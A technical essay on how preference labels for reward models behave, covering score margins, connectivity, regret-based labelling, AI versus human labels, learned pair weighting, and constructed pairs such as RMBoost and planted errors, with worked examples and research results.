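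Many synthetic labels are noiseless in this sense. West-of-N, which pairs the best and worst of 64 samples, always marks the response with the higher preference-model score as chosen. A script that swaps capital cities always marks the swapped version as rejected. If Canberra beats Sydney every time, no finite difference in scores fits perfectly, because raising Canberra's lead from 5 to 10 still lowers the loss. Canberra's final lead depends on the network, the other pairs and when training stops, so it is a poor measure of how serious the error is. A developer who wants the model to treat the wrong city as a worse error than a spelling mistake could add pairs that compare the two kinds of flawed answer directly.

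Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses needs only to rank them as the true reward would, and that the Bradley-Terry model is just one way to learn such a ranking. But the size of the differences between scores also matters when the training objective penalises a policy for drifting from its starting point, because doubling every score keeps the order but halves the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

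The size of the difference also matters when chance affects the outcome. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a risky one with an equal chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. The agent should take the risk if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a noiseless labeller who compares outcomes will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so the labels can't show which action is better.

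### How much a limited number of pairs reveals

Real datasets are finite, and each response usually appears in just one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Arena, where 130 chatbots had played an average of over 26,000 matches each. Arena needs only one score per chatbot, while a reward model has to score thousands of responses from half as many comparisons, and then score responses that nobody compared. It can only do this by generalising from features that responses share. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can do this, given enough pairs and a true reward that varies smoothly with the network's input.

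Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that determine how many pairs it takes. One is the *margin* of a pair, which is the difference between the true scores of its two responses. An error of 1.5 in the reward model's estimate of the margin can reverse the order of the responses if the true margin is 0.5, but not if it is 2.

*Connectivity* describes how well the comparisons in the training data constrain scores elsewhere. To calculate it, look for two scoring functions $f$ and $g$ that agree as closely as possible on the training pairs while disagreeing as much as possible on the test responses. Writing $\Delta f$ for the difference that $f$ gives between the two responses in a pair, the definition is

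$$\lambda = \inf_{f, g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\left[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}\left[f - g\right]}$$

The variance is taken within each prompt and then averaged over prompts, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't count as disagreement. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two reward models can fit the training pairs almost equally well and still disagree about the test responses.

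For a single prompt where each response has its own free score and all responses count equally, Pukdee and colleagues show that connectivity equals the number of responses multiplied by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair is compared. The table applies this formula to three responses.

| Canberra–Sydney | Sydney–Vienna | Canberra–Vienna | Connectivity |
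|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of comparisons | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | none | 1.5 |
| 99% | 1% | none | 0.045 |
| all | none | none | 0 |

In the third row, Vienna's score depends on one comparison in a hundred. In the last row, it could be anything.

The same definition also detects shortcuts when the reward model scores features. In the famous-city dataset, a function that rewards correctness and one that rewards obscurity can give the same score difference on every training pair, so the top of the fraction is zero. The two functions give different score differences for Paris and Lyon, so the bottom is not zero. Connectivity is therefore zero for any test that includes this pair, however many more training pairs of the same kind the developer collects.

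Margin and connectivity come together in a lower limit on accuracy. Let $\text{Acc}$ be the share of test pairs that the trained model puts in the same order as the target score $r^*$. With high probability,

$$\text{Acc} \;\geq\; \sup_{k > 0} \left[ \Pr\big(|\Delta_{r^*}| \geq k\big) - \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2 \lambda} \right]$$

Here $k$ is a cut-off we can choose freely. The first term is the share of test pairs whose true margin is at least $k$. The second is an upper bound on the share of pairs whose estimated margin is off by $k$ or more. $D$ is a constant, and $\text{Comp}$ increases with the network's flexibility and decreases with the number of training pairs. The bound assumes that the network can represent the target score and that the pairs come from generators that match it.

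Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, 80% have at least 1 and 50% have at least 2, and that $D \cdot \text{Comp} / \lambda$ is 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 guarantees an accuracy of 0.9 − 0.8 = 10%, because the error term is divided by 0.5², or 0.25. A cut-off of 1 gives the best guarantee of the three, 60%, and a cut-off of 2 gives 45%. If connectivity were ten times higher, the cut-off of 0.5 would guarantee 82%. Actual accuracy may be much higher.

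Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation with 16 items, each a list of 128 random numbers. Every item served as both a prompt and a response. A small neural network with fixed weights supplied the true scores, between −1 and 1, and another with the same architecture learned from the simulated pairs. In one experiment, they kept the order of the responses but spaced their scores evenly, so that neighbours were 0.125 apart. With few training pairs, the even spacing raised accuracy substantially, especially on the pairs whose scores had been closest together. The advantage shrank as the dataset grew.

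Another experiment varied how often the bad generator produced responses with low or high true scores. Connectivity was low when nearly all the rejected responses were very easy to beat, or nearly all very hard. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and deliberately increasing it helped only when the margins were already large.

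However, the "easy" pairs in this simulation differ from what a developer would normally call easy. The formula for matching a target score makes the good generator depend on the bad one. When the bad generator produces mostly the lowest-scoring items, the good one does too, so most comparisons are between a few poor responses, and other responses rarely appear. We can therefore learn little from the result about pairs of one excellent and one terrible response.

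Sun and colleagues' analysis suggests a different problem with such lopsided pairs. Their bound on the error in a score difference contains the term $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is roughly the probability that one response wins. The term is 4 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 101 when $p$ is 0.99. A response that wins 99% of the time is 4.6 points ahead, and one that wins 99.9% of the time is 6.9 points ahead, but telling these cases apart takes many labels. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. This is consistent with the benefit of large margins, because a pair can be easy to rank even if its exact margin is hard to estimate.

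### When the labels follow a different rule

All of this assumes that the training formula matches the rule by which labellers choose. For agents that act over many steps, the usual assumption is that people compare the *partial return* of two short clips, the sum of the rewards within each one. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret* instead, which is how far the agent's actions fall short of the best available. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

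$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect from that point on.

Suppose every step loses the agent 1 point and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so that $V^*(\text{start}) = -5$. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other, it takes two steps away from the goal and ends seven steps away, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

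Knox and colleagues tested which rule people follow by teaching participants a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid and asking them to compare clips of a van. The known reward was 50 points for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and small losses or gains along the way. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. That is an improvement over guessing of about 0.18 bits per pair for regret and 0.11 for partial return. Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted them well.

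Knox and colleagues then learned a reward from these human labels under each assumption and trained an agent on it. With about 180 or more preferences, both assumptions led to nearly optimal driving, although regret almost always did slightly better. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, regret led to nearly optimal driving more often. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help partial return, and without those pairs it produced policies worse than random driving.

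Partial return can also fail when people's preferences follow it perfectly. If we add 2 points to every step in the grid example, each step's reward changes from -1 to +1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the preference between them doesn't change. But the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever and keep collecting points. Regret doesn't have this problem, because moving toward the goal would now count as a mistake and the preferences would change.

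*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when labels follow regret but the developer assumes they follow partial return. The best-fitting function then scores each action by how much value it loses compared with the best action. In the grid, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2. An agent that maximised this score would still head for the goal. But direct trips of 5 and 20 steps would both score 0, so the function would be no use for deciding whether a trip is worth making.

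For chatbots, the two rules often give the same answer. Knox and colleagues note that the rules coincide when both clips start in the same state, both run to the end of the task and chance plays no part. Two complete answers to one factual question meet these conditions, but two replies may not if the conversation continues. A clarifying question, for example, has little value in itself but may lead to a much better answer later, and a labeller might judge it by either rule.

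### Other assumptions that real pairs break

The two-generator result requires the chosen and rejected responses to be independent, which edited pairs are not. If an editor copies an answer and changes only the city, both versions have the same opening, so an opening like "Great question!" can't predict the label. This removes the shortcut, but the pairs then contain no information about how to score the opening. The reward model may still score it higher because of other pairs or because of what the underlying language model learned earlier. In Pukdee and colleagues' terms, connectivity is zero for a test in which the opening varies, provided the network can score the opening separately.

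Independence isn't necessary for the Bradley-Terry model to fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever the model fits a set of preferences, some pair of independent generators would have produced the same preferences. But those hypothetical generators need not differ in the quality the developer had in mind.

Labellers' mistakes rarely follow the assumed formula exactly, and it isn't clear how much this matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the related problem of inferring what someone wants from their actions. They argue that any realistic model of human behaviour will contain some error, so we need to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one. They also cite experiments in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors and better models caused smaller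 ones.

Labels from several people add another difficulty, because pairs alone can't show what kinds of people produced them. Suppose half of users rank three weekend plans A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each plan then beats each of the others 50% of the time, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but the favourite of a third of users in the second, yet a reward model trained on the pairs would give all three plans the same score in both. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that distinguishing such populations takes rankings of at least three responses.

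## How do AI labels compare with human labels as training data for a reward model?

A reward model can predict held-out labels well when they are consistent with its training labels, even if both are wrong. So training one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels, then testing each on held-out labels of its own kind, doesn't show which labels are more accurate.

### Why accuracy can mislead

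Suppose one response in every pair is better. Human annotators pick it 70% of the time and make random mistakes. An AI judge picks it 85% of the time, but its mistakes follow a rule, such as preferring the more confident-sounding answer to geography questions. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly will score only 70% on held-out human labels, while one that copies all the judge's choices will score 100% on held-out AI labels, although it ranks only 85% of the pairs correctly.

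Testing both models on the same human labels ranks them correctly but shrinks the measured gap between them from the real 15 points to 6. The model that copies the judge scores 64% because it matches the annotators when both are right (0.85 × 0.7) and when both are wrong (0.15 × 0.3).

The accuracy of the labels is also a poor guide to what a model can learn from them. With unlimited human labels, the ideal Bradley-Terry score puts the better response ahead by 0.85 in every pair, so the ranking is perfect despite the errors in the labels. Unlimited AI labels only produce a perfect copy of the judge, including its mistakes. With few labels, though, AI labels are better. If five annotators vote on a pair, the majority is wrong 16% of the time, about as often as the judge, and it takes eleven annotators to halve that rate. A reward model pools labels from similar pairs instead of counting votes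 on one pair, but random errors cancel in much the same way. Errors from a bias that most annotators share, such as a preference for long answers, don't cancel however many labels are collected.

Random errors are also behind the ceiling of 60 to 70% that Lambert and colleagues gave for older human test sets. That ceiling doesn't apply to all human data, and a model can match human labels more often than annotators match each other. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of 50 language models. On average, the classifiers matched 75.6% of the human labels in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons on which two people agree 64.6% of the time. This is possible because both people make mistakes. If two annotators are each right 77% of the time and err independently, they agree on about 65% of pairs (0.77² + 0.23²), while a perfect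 model would match either of them on 77%.

A model that has learned the annotators' shared habits could score higher still. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that their main reward model scored 77.3% on a benchmark of real human preferences, while no earlier open reward model in their comparison scored above 64.2%. The benchmark doesn't show how much of that gain came from judging quality better rather than from predicting people's habits.

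### The same responses with two sets of labels

A fair comparison keeps the prompts and responses the same and changes only the labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* comes closest to this. Its AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with 68.1% of the Arena users' votes. Gemini was instructed to choose the response that better satisfied the user, using criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. If Gemini and the users made mistakes independently, we can calculate Gemini's accuracy from an assumed accuracy for the users.

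| Users pick the better response | Gemini picks the better response |
|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 95% of the time |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 100% | 68% |

If Gemini and the users shared some biases, those biases would make them agree more often, and Gemini would be less accurate than the table suggests.

The experiment then trained a small reward model built on a half-billion-parameter language model, using 45,000 human labels, 110,000 Gemini labels, or both. It used more AI labels because they are much cheaper. The human and AI labels covered different randomly chosen pairs from the same pool. The test set, Expert, consisted of 547 held-out Arena pairs with human labels and sophisticated, domain-specific prompts.

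Under ordinary training, the human labels gave the lowest test loss, even though there were fewer than half as many of them as AI labels. The AI labels alone did poorly. Adding 110,000 AI labels to the human labels gave better results than the AI labels alone, but no better than the human labels alone.

The test favours the human labels in one respect, because Arena users supplied both those training labels and the test labels. The model trained on AI labels has to transfer to labels from a different source. If Arena users prefer long or heavily formatted answers, the model trained on human labels can score higher by learning that preference.

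Measuring loss instead of accuracy may also have made the AI labels look worse. As in the example of the weekend trip, labels from a consistent judge hide disagreement among users. This can make a reward model overconfident, which can give it a high loss even if it ranks the responses well. Dividing all its scores by a constant would then remove much of the excess loss without changing the rankings. We can't tell from the losses whether the model trained on Gemini's labels was overconfident or ranked the responses badly.

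The paper's appendices repeat the comparison with 77,000 human labels, 77,000 AI labels and a mixture, which removes the difference in dataset size. They show the results as curves, without figures for the losses or a conclusion about which labels did better. But dataset size can hardly explain why the human labels did better in the main experiment, since there were more AI labels than human ones.

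### Weighting pairs by their effect on a trusted set

Ordinary training weights every pair equally. The paper's method instead gives each pair its own weight, learned from a small set of trusted pairs. For the Expert test, the trusted set was another 3,000 human-labelled Expert pairs.

Every weight $w_i$ starts at 1, and the training loss is the weighted sum of the losses on the individual pairs. After a stretch of training, the method measures the model's loss on the trusted set, $L_{\text{trusted}}$. It then works backwards through the training steps to calculate how that loss would have changed if a given pair had counted slightly more. This derivative is called a metagradient. Each weight then moves in the direction that lowers the trusted loss, but never below zero:

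$$w_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; w_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L_{\text{trusted}}}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

The step size $\eta$ is a number the developer chooses. Training continues with the new weights, and the whole run repeats several times.

Suppose the trusted set contains Paris chosen over Lyon. Training on Ankara over Istanbul encourages a preference for less famous cities, so giving this pair more weight might raise the trusted loss at a rate of 0.5. Training on Paris over Marseille might lower it at the same rate. With a step size of 0.4, the Ankara pair's weight falls to 0.8 and the Marseille pair's weight rises to 1.2. A low weight means that, given the other pairs, training on this one moves the model away from the trusted preferences. This can happen even when the label is correct, as it is for the Ankara pair.

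With learned weights, the model trained only on AI labels came much closer to the human-only model, and the model trained on both had the lowest loss. So the Gemini labels contained useful information that the 45,000 human labels lacked, but ordinary training couldn't use it. The human-only model in this comparison also had learned weights, so the 3,000 trusted pairs don't explain the combined model's lead. But those pairs mean that the weighted AI-only model still relied on some human labels.

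A simplified mathematical model in the same paper suggests why weighting helps with AI labels in particular. Half of the model's training labels are correct, and the rest have a small error that depends on an irrelevant feature. The error persists with more data of the same kind, and further training on a few trusted examples can't fully remove it. But those examples are enough to identify a subset of the original data that gives almost the right answer, and the remaining error approaches zero as the dataset grows. The proof assumes linear regression and a perfect search over subsets, which the real method only approximates.

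Weighting also helped with human labels. The test set contained science, mathematics and coding pairs, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking the solution. On this set, the small reward model trained on all 155,577 Arena votes had a loss of 0.663, only 0.04 bits per pair better than guessing. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557, which is 0.20 bits better than guessing. For these subjects, the model learned very little from ordinary users' votes until the method picked out the relevant ones.

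The trusted pairs could also have served as ordinary training data. The paper compared several ways of dividing a set of science and coding pairs, which it added to a base of 33,000 human-labelled pairs. Reserving 250 of the science and coding pairs to set the weights and training on the rest gave the lowest test loss at every set size tested. The main drawback is the computation needed to differentiate through training, but the weights can be reused. Weights learned with the half-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters trained on human-labelled data.

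### Earlier comparisons

Researchers asked whether AI labels could replace human ones well before this experiment, usually under the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI feedback could perform as well as human feedback, a result Pace and colleagues cite in their work on West-of-N. But the early comparisons often changed other things along with the source of the label.

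Pace and colleagues trained a preference model, the teacher, on half of a human-labelled dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. For each remaining post, the teacher picked the best and worst of 64 new summaries to form a synthetic pair. They then trained a new reward model on the human and synthetic pairs together and measured its accuracy on held-out human pairs. They also used the reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, and had a separate preference model compare that pick with an ordinary summary.

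| Training data | Accuracy on human pairs | Win rate of the chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus two random summaries ranked by the teacher | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus the best summary against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus the best summary against the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

In Pace and colleagues' main experiments, West-of-N helped about as much as adding the same number of human-labelled pairs, or more. It raised accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points, compared with about one point from doubling the human data in earlier work they cite. They think much of the advantage arose because the West-of-N pairs contained summaries from the policy about to be trained, while the human-labelled summaries often came from other models. The result doesn't show that the teacher would label any given pair better than a person.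 When the teacher ranked two random summaries, its labels slightly lowered the new reward model's accuracy.

In the third row, pairing the best summary with a random one lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, yet the reward model picked better summaries. Someone comparing label sources by accuracy alone would have rejected these pairs.

Pace and colleagues show that if the teacher's estimate of each preference probability is never off by more than $\epsilon$, then with enough samples the best-against-worst synthetic label is correct with a probability of at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. An error of at most 0.1 would therefore guarantee a probability of at least 80%. But the error limit must hold for every estimate, and a search through many responses for the highest and lowest scores is likely to select ones that the teacher misjudges. Pace and colleagues also raise this danger, but saw no sign of it with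 up to 64 samples.

The teacher had learned from human labels, so these pairs extended human data instead of replacing it. A fully synthetic version replaced the human-labelled half with labels from PaLM 2, another Google model. Pace and colleagues say the resulting reward models performed similarly to those that started from human labels. Some of their evidence comes from GPT-4's ratings, and they acknowledge that GPT-4 may have been biased towards the models trained on AI labels.

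Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used no human preference labels. They had a language model answer an instruction, then write a related but different instruction and answer that one well. The second answer became the rejected response to the original instruction. For example, a good explanation of how to reach Canberra could be the rejected answer to a question about how to reach Sydney.

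Wang and colleagues used these constructed pairs to train a judge, a language model that reads both responses, reasons about them in words and names a winner. The judge attempted each pair up to 15 times, and they kept an attempt that reached the right verdict for the next round of training. After five rounds, the judge's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 88.3. They also trained the same language model as a judge on about 10,000 human annotations from HelpSteer2.

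| Model | Training labels | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Constructed | 88.3 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Judge | HelpSteer2 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Reward model | HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

This comparison tests transfer, and among the judges, the one trained on constructed pairs scored highest. But most of its lead came from the Chat Hard section, which has trick questions and subtly different instructions. The rejected answers in the constructed pairs also respond to a subtly different instruction, so its training data was unusually similar to that part of the test. On reasoning, the judge trained on human labels scored 5.7 points higher. On MT-Bench, training on the constructed pairs raised agreement with people only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

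NVIDIA's reward model, shown in the last row, was trained on the same human dataset and beat both judges. Wang and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the constructed pairs, and one might not learn as much from them as the judge did. The judge can write out its reasoning and compare the two responses directly, while a reward model has to score each response separately.

### How much care goes into a human label

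A human label can be a chatbot user's quick vote or a judgment reached after an hour of research. Liu and colleagues measured how much the extra care helps. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and set out to select and correct them.

In the first stage of their procedure, human annotators verified a small set of pairs. The current reward model was then evaluated on this set, and its mistakes determined which unverified pairs to label next. Several language models labelled those pairs, given similar human-verified examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human help, which brought the curated total to 26 million.

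To see which parts mattered, Liu and colleagues took a reward model trained on a starting dataset and added pairs curated in different ways. They measured the average score across several benchmarks, so this is again a test of transfer. Curation by language models alone improved the score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while human curation improved it by 2.3 points. When the language models were shown similar human-verified examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than when they worked alone. That is still well short of human curation, but it requires little extra human work.

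A second experiment varied the information and procedure that human annotators used. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. When annotators also had a list of qualities to look for, written by a language model, the gain was 1.1 points. When they followed the full procedure, which required them to check factual claims with a search engine and run the code in programming tasks, the gain was 3.2 points.

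Liu and colleagues gave the annotators a different set of pairs for each condition, and reward models trained on those sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. So the gain from unaided human judgement could be chance, like the gain from unaided language models. The large improvement came from people who checked their answers, often with the help of AI systems, so the labels weren't purely human, even though annotators had to make the final decision themselves. An AI judge with a search engine and a way to run code might narrow the gap, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one under the same conditions. They also suggest that their language models may have been weak judges.

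Curation mattered more than quantity. In an early version of the dataset, training on another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. Many of the uncurated labels may have been reversed. When Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs they had discarded and added these to the training data, the average score of their largest reward model across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

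### Labels that another model disputes

An existing reward model can flag suspect labels much more cheaply than people can. In the agreement test by Djuhera and colleagues, FsfairX contradicted 20 to 30% of the labels in both the AI-scored UltraFeedback and the human-scored HelpSteer. A second reward model led to similar conclusions. In HelpSteer, FsfairX usually gave the two responses in a pair similar scores, so many of the labels it contradicted there probably compared responses of nearly equal quality.

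Djuhera and colleagues tested whether removing disputed pairs helps by training language models on the datasets. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They built a new dataset from all five sources, keeping only pairs with a well-written prompt, a chosen response that FsfairX scored above the rejected one, and a high enough score for the chosen response. The new dataset had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets.

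A Llama model trained on the filtered pairs averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO. A Qwen model averaged 60.5, compared with 59.6. Djuhera and colleagues then added 20,000 more pairs, mostly mathematics and code, which raised the Llama average to 56.0 and the Qwen average to 62.1. Filtering made the dataset smaller without lowering the average, but restoring the right mix of subjects improved the models more. We can't tell from this experiment how many of the disputed labels were wrong, because the filter also removed pairs for other reasons.

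### What a verdict leaves out

An AI judge that gives the wrong label may still contain the information needed for the right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for it by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a judge's internal activations, to predict human labels without changing the judge. The table shows the average agreement with human labels for three ways of reading the same 50 judges. It also shows how well response lengths alone predict the labels.

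| Test pairs | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Probe | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% | 80% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% | 96% |
| Arena | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% | 59% |
| JudgeBench | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 52% |

LLMBar's adversarial part pairs each better answer with a worse one that looks better on the surface, which is why the judges' verdicts are less accurate than chance. The probe reaches 84.6% there, but a rule that always picks the shorter answer does nearly as well. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length, position and several other surface features before training the probe. It still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So the judges did represent something about quality that their verdicts did not reflect, but much less than one would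 infer from the 84.6%.

On Arena pairs, which are closer to what developers usually collect, the probe improved little on the judges' verdicts. Showing each pair to the judge in both orders and averaging the results gained 5 points by cancelling the judge's position bias, and the probe added only another 1.5. So when these judges disagree with Arena users, a simple classifier usually can't recover the users' preference from the judges' activations. The judges may weigh the responses differently than users do, or the users' votes may be noisy.

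The length column can help predict when a probe is worthwhile. Across eight sets of test pairs, a probe improved more on the verdict when length was a better predictor of the human label (rank correlation 0.90). Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when length alone predicts at least about 75% of the labels. Both this check and the probe need some human labels.

A bare label also discards the judge's confidence in its verdict, which a developer might otherwise use as a margin or to filter out doubtful pairs. On LLMBar, the judges' confidence was worse than chance at predicting which verdicts were right, so using it would not have made the labels more trustworthy. The probe's confidence predicted this much better.

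Mukherjee and Sitaram also used DPO to train small language models on the same pairs labelled in three ways, with a judge's verdicts, the probe's predictions and the original human choices. They tested each model against human labels on held-out pairs. On LLMBar, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 46% with the verdicts, 79% with the probe's labels and 83% with the human labels, though on only 80 test pairs. On RewardBench 2, a model of the same size reached 91%, 93% and 96%, respectively. Human labels did best in all five comparisons, but they had the advantage of coming from the same datasets as the test labels.

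## When a pair is built to differ in quality, does the reward model learn the quality or the construction?

A constructed pair avoids the mistakes of an AI judge, because the developer decides which response will be worse before anyone writes it. But the method used to make a response worse may also change it in other ways. If a strong model writes all the chosen responses and a weak one writes all the rejected ones, the two responses in every pair differ in authorship as well as quality, and authorship may be easier to detect. Under the earlier log-ratio formula, the ideal score for such pairs measures the evidence about which model wrote a response.

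### Choosing the label before writing the second response

An AI labeller normally receives two finished responses and decides which is better. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reverses this order. A language model writes one response, the developer sets the label to "more preferred" or "less preferred", and the model then writes a second response to match. Its prompt for the second response includes the first response, the label and a list of qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, relevance and completeness. In one example, the model receives a summary of a Reddit post and has to write another with worse coverage and accuracy. An AI labeller can then check the pair and discard it if the label looks wrong.

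The idea is that language models are better at improving or worsening an answer on request than at weighing several qualities to compare two answers. An earlier method, RLCD, also fixes the label in advance, but it generates the two responses separately, from a prompt for a good answer and a prompt for a bad one.

Shen and colleagues analyse the method with a ratio. For a prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and label $l$, it compares how often the labelled pair occurs in the synthetic data and in real data:

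$$\beta = \frac{P_{\text{synthetic}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}{P_{\text{real}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}$$

Training on the synthetic pairs is equivalent to training on real ones with each pair weighted by $\beta$, so there would be no bias if $\beta$ were always 1. Suppose people prefer the Canberra answer to the Sydney answer 95% of the time, and an AI labeller reverses 20% of their labels. Sydney then wins in 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23% of the synthetic labels instead of 5%, so $\beta$ is 0.23 / 0.05 = 4.6 for the pair with that label. A constructed pair with the right label avoids this problem but has another, because the language model might rarely write a response like the second one unless instructed to.

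The derivation for RMBoost drops the probability that people would agree with the label, on the grounds that swapping the two responses and reversing the label evens it out. Swapping balances how often the first response wins across the dataset, but it doesn't change whether people would agree with the label on a given pair. If the language model tries to spoil a summary and accidentally improves it, $\beta$ is large for the same reason as when an AI labeller makes a mistake. So the analysis assumes that the constructed labels are accurate. The experiments give some support for this assumption, since skipping the final check lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, though the check may have missed some errors.

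The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on two small versions of Google's Gemini. The test pairs come from the same datasets as the original training pairs.

| Reward model | Test pairs | Original pairs only | RMBoost pairs only | Original and RMBoost | Original and RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-1 | Question answering | 63.7% | 61.3% | 68.0% | 64.1% |
| Nano-1 | UltraFeedback | 79.7% | 74.6% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
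| Nano-1 | Reddit summaries | 74.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 76.6% |
| Nano-2 | Question answering | 67.6% | 60.6% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| Nano-2 | UltraFeedback | 93.0% | 79.3% | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| Nano-2 | Reddit summaries | 80.5% | 73.4% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Reward models trained only on RMBoost pairs scored 2 to 14 points lower than those trained on the original pairs. They may have learned shortcuts, but the original pairs also had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test. Adding RMBoost pairs to the original ones helped in every comparison, by up to 10.5 points for Nano-1 but at most 2.3 for Nano-2, which was already more accurate. A model trained on both is also less vulnerable to shortcuts, because the original pairs can contradict a rule that works only on the constructed ones.

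Naming the qualities mattered more than checking the labels. When Shen and colleagues replaced the list of qualities with general words such as "good" and "bad", Nano-1's accuracy on the mixture fell by 1.6 to 4.3 points. On question answering, the change removed the whole gain from the synthetic pairs.

If half of the second responses are better than the first and half are worse, whether a response was rewritten doesn't predict the label. But improved and spoiled responses can still have recognisable features. In the question-answering data, the preferred response tended to be longer with both RMBoost and RLCD. The RMBoost length ratios were closer to those in the original pairs, which Shen and colleagues regard as part of the reason for RMBoost's success. This similarity might improve a reward model's test results without making it better at judging answers, since a preference for length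 that helps on one set of pairs also helps on another with the same bias.

One variant always used an existing high-quality answer as the chosen response and had the model write a worse one, so a reward model could label the synthetic pairs correctly from authorship alone. When these pairs were mixed with the original ones, accuracy still rose by 0.8 points on question answering and 2.0 on Reddit summaries, but it fell by 0.8 on UltraFeedback. On the first two, the benefit of better answers outweighed any harm from the shortcut.

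### Planting an error in a good answer

In the RMBoost procedure, the language model can rewrite the whole response, but other developers change only a detail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how, for conversations about images, Meta had a language model add subtle but meaningful errors to good answers, such as a different object, a changed attribute or a calculation mistake. The original answer became the chosen response and the edited copy the rejected one.

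The text-only language model that made the edits couldn't see the images. Suppose a photo shows a yellow taxi, and the edited answer calls it purple. A reward model can reject this answer without looking at the photo, because purple taxis are rare. Even a more plausible change may fit the surrounding sentences slightly less well than the original words. Only the rejected answers were edited, so any such sign of editing predicts the label.

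ByteDance's developers avoided this method when they built Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles images and text. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), reward models trained on pairs with inserted errors often fail to generalise because they learn the patterns that distinguish edited responses from originals. The report cites three earlier studies for this claim but presents no experiment of its own to test it. One, by Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), is about multimodal reward models that rely on spurious correlations within a single type of input, as a reward model would if it judged the taxi from the text alone.

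ByteDance's developers collected prompts with known answers and told the model to use a particular format, such as ending with "Final Answer:". They sampled several responses to each prompt instead of editing answers, then had existing models check the responses for correctness and format. Correct responses in the right format ranked highest, followed by wrong responses in the right format and then wrong responses in the wrong format. A model made the mistakes in these responses while trying to answer, so they contain no traces of editing.

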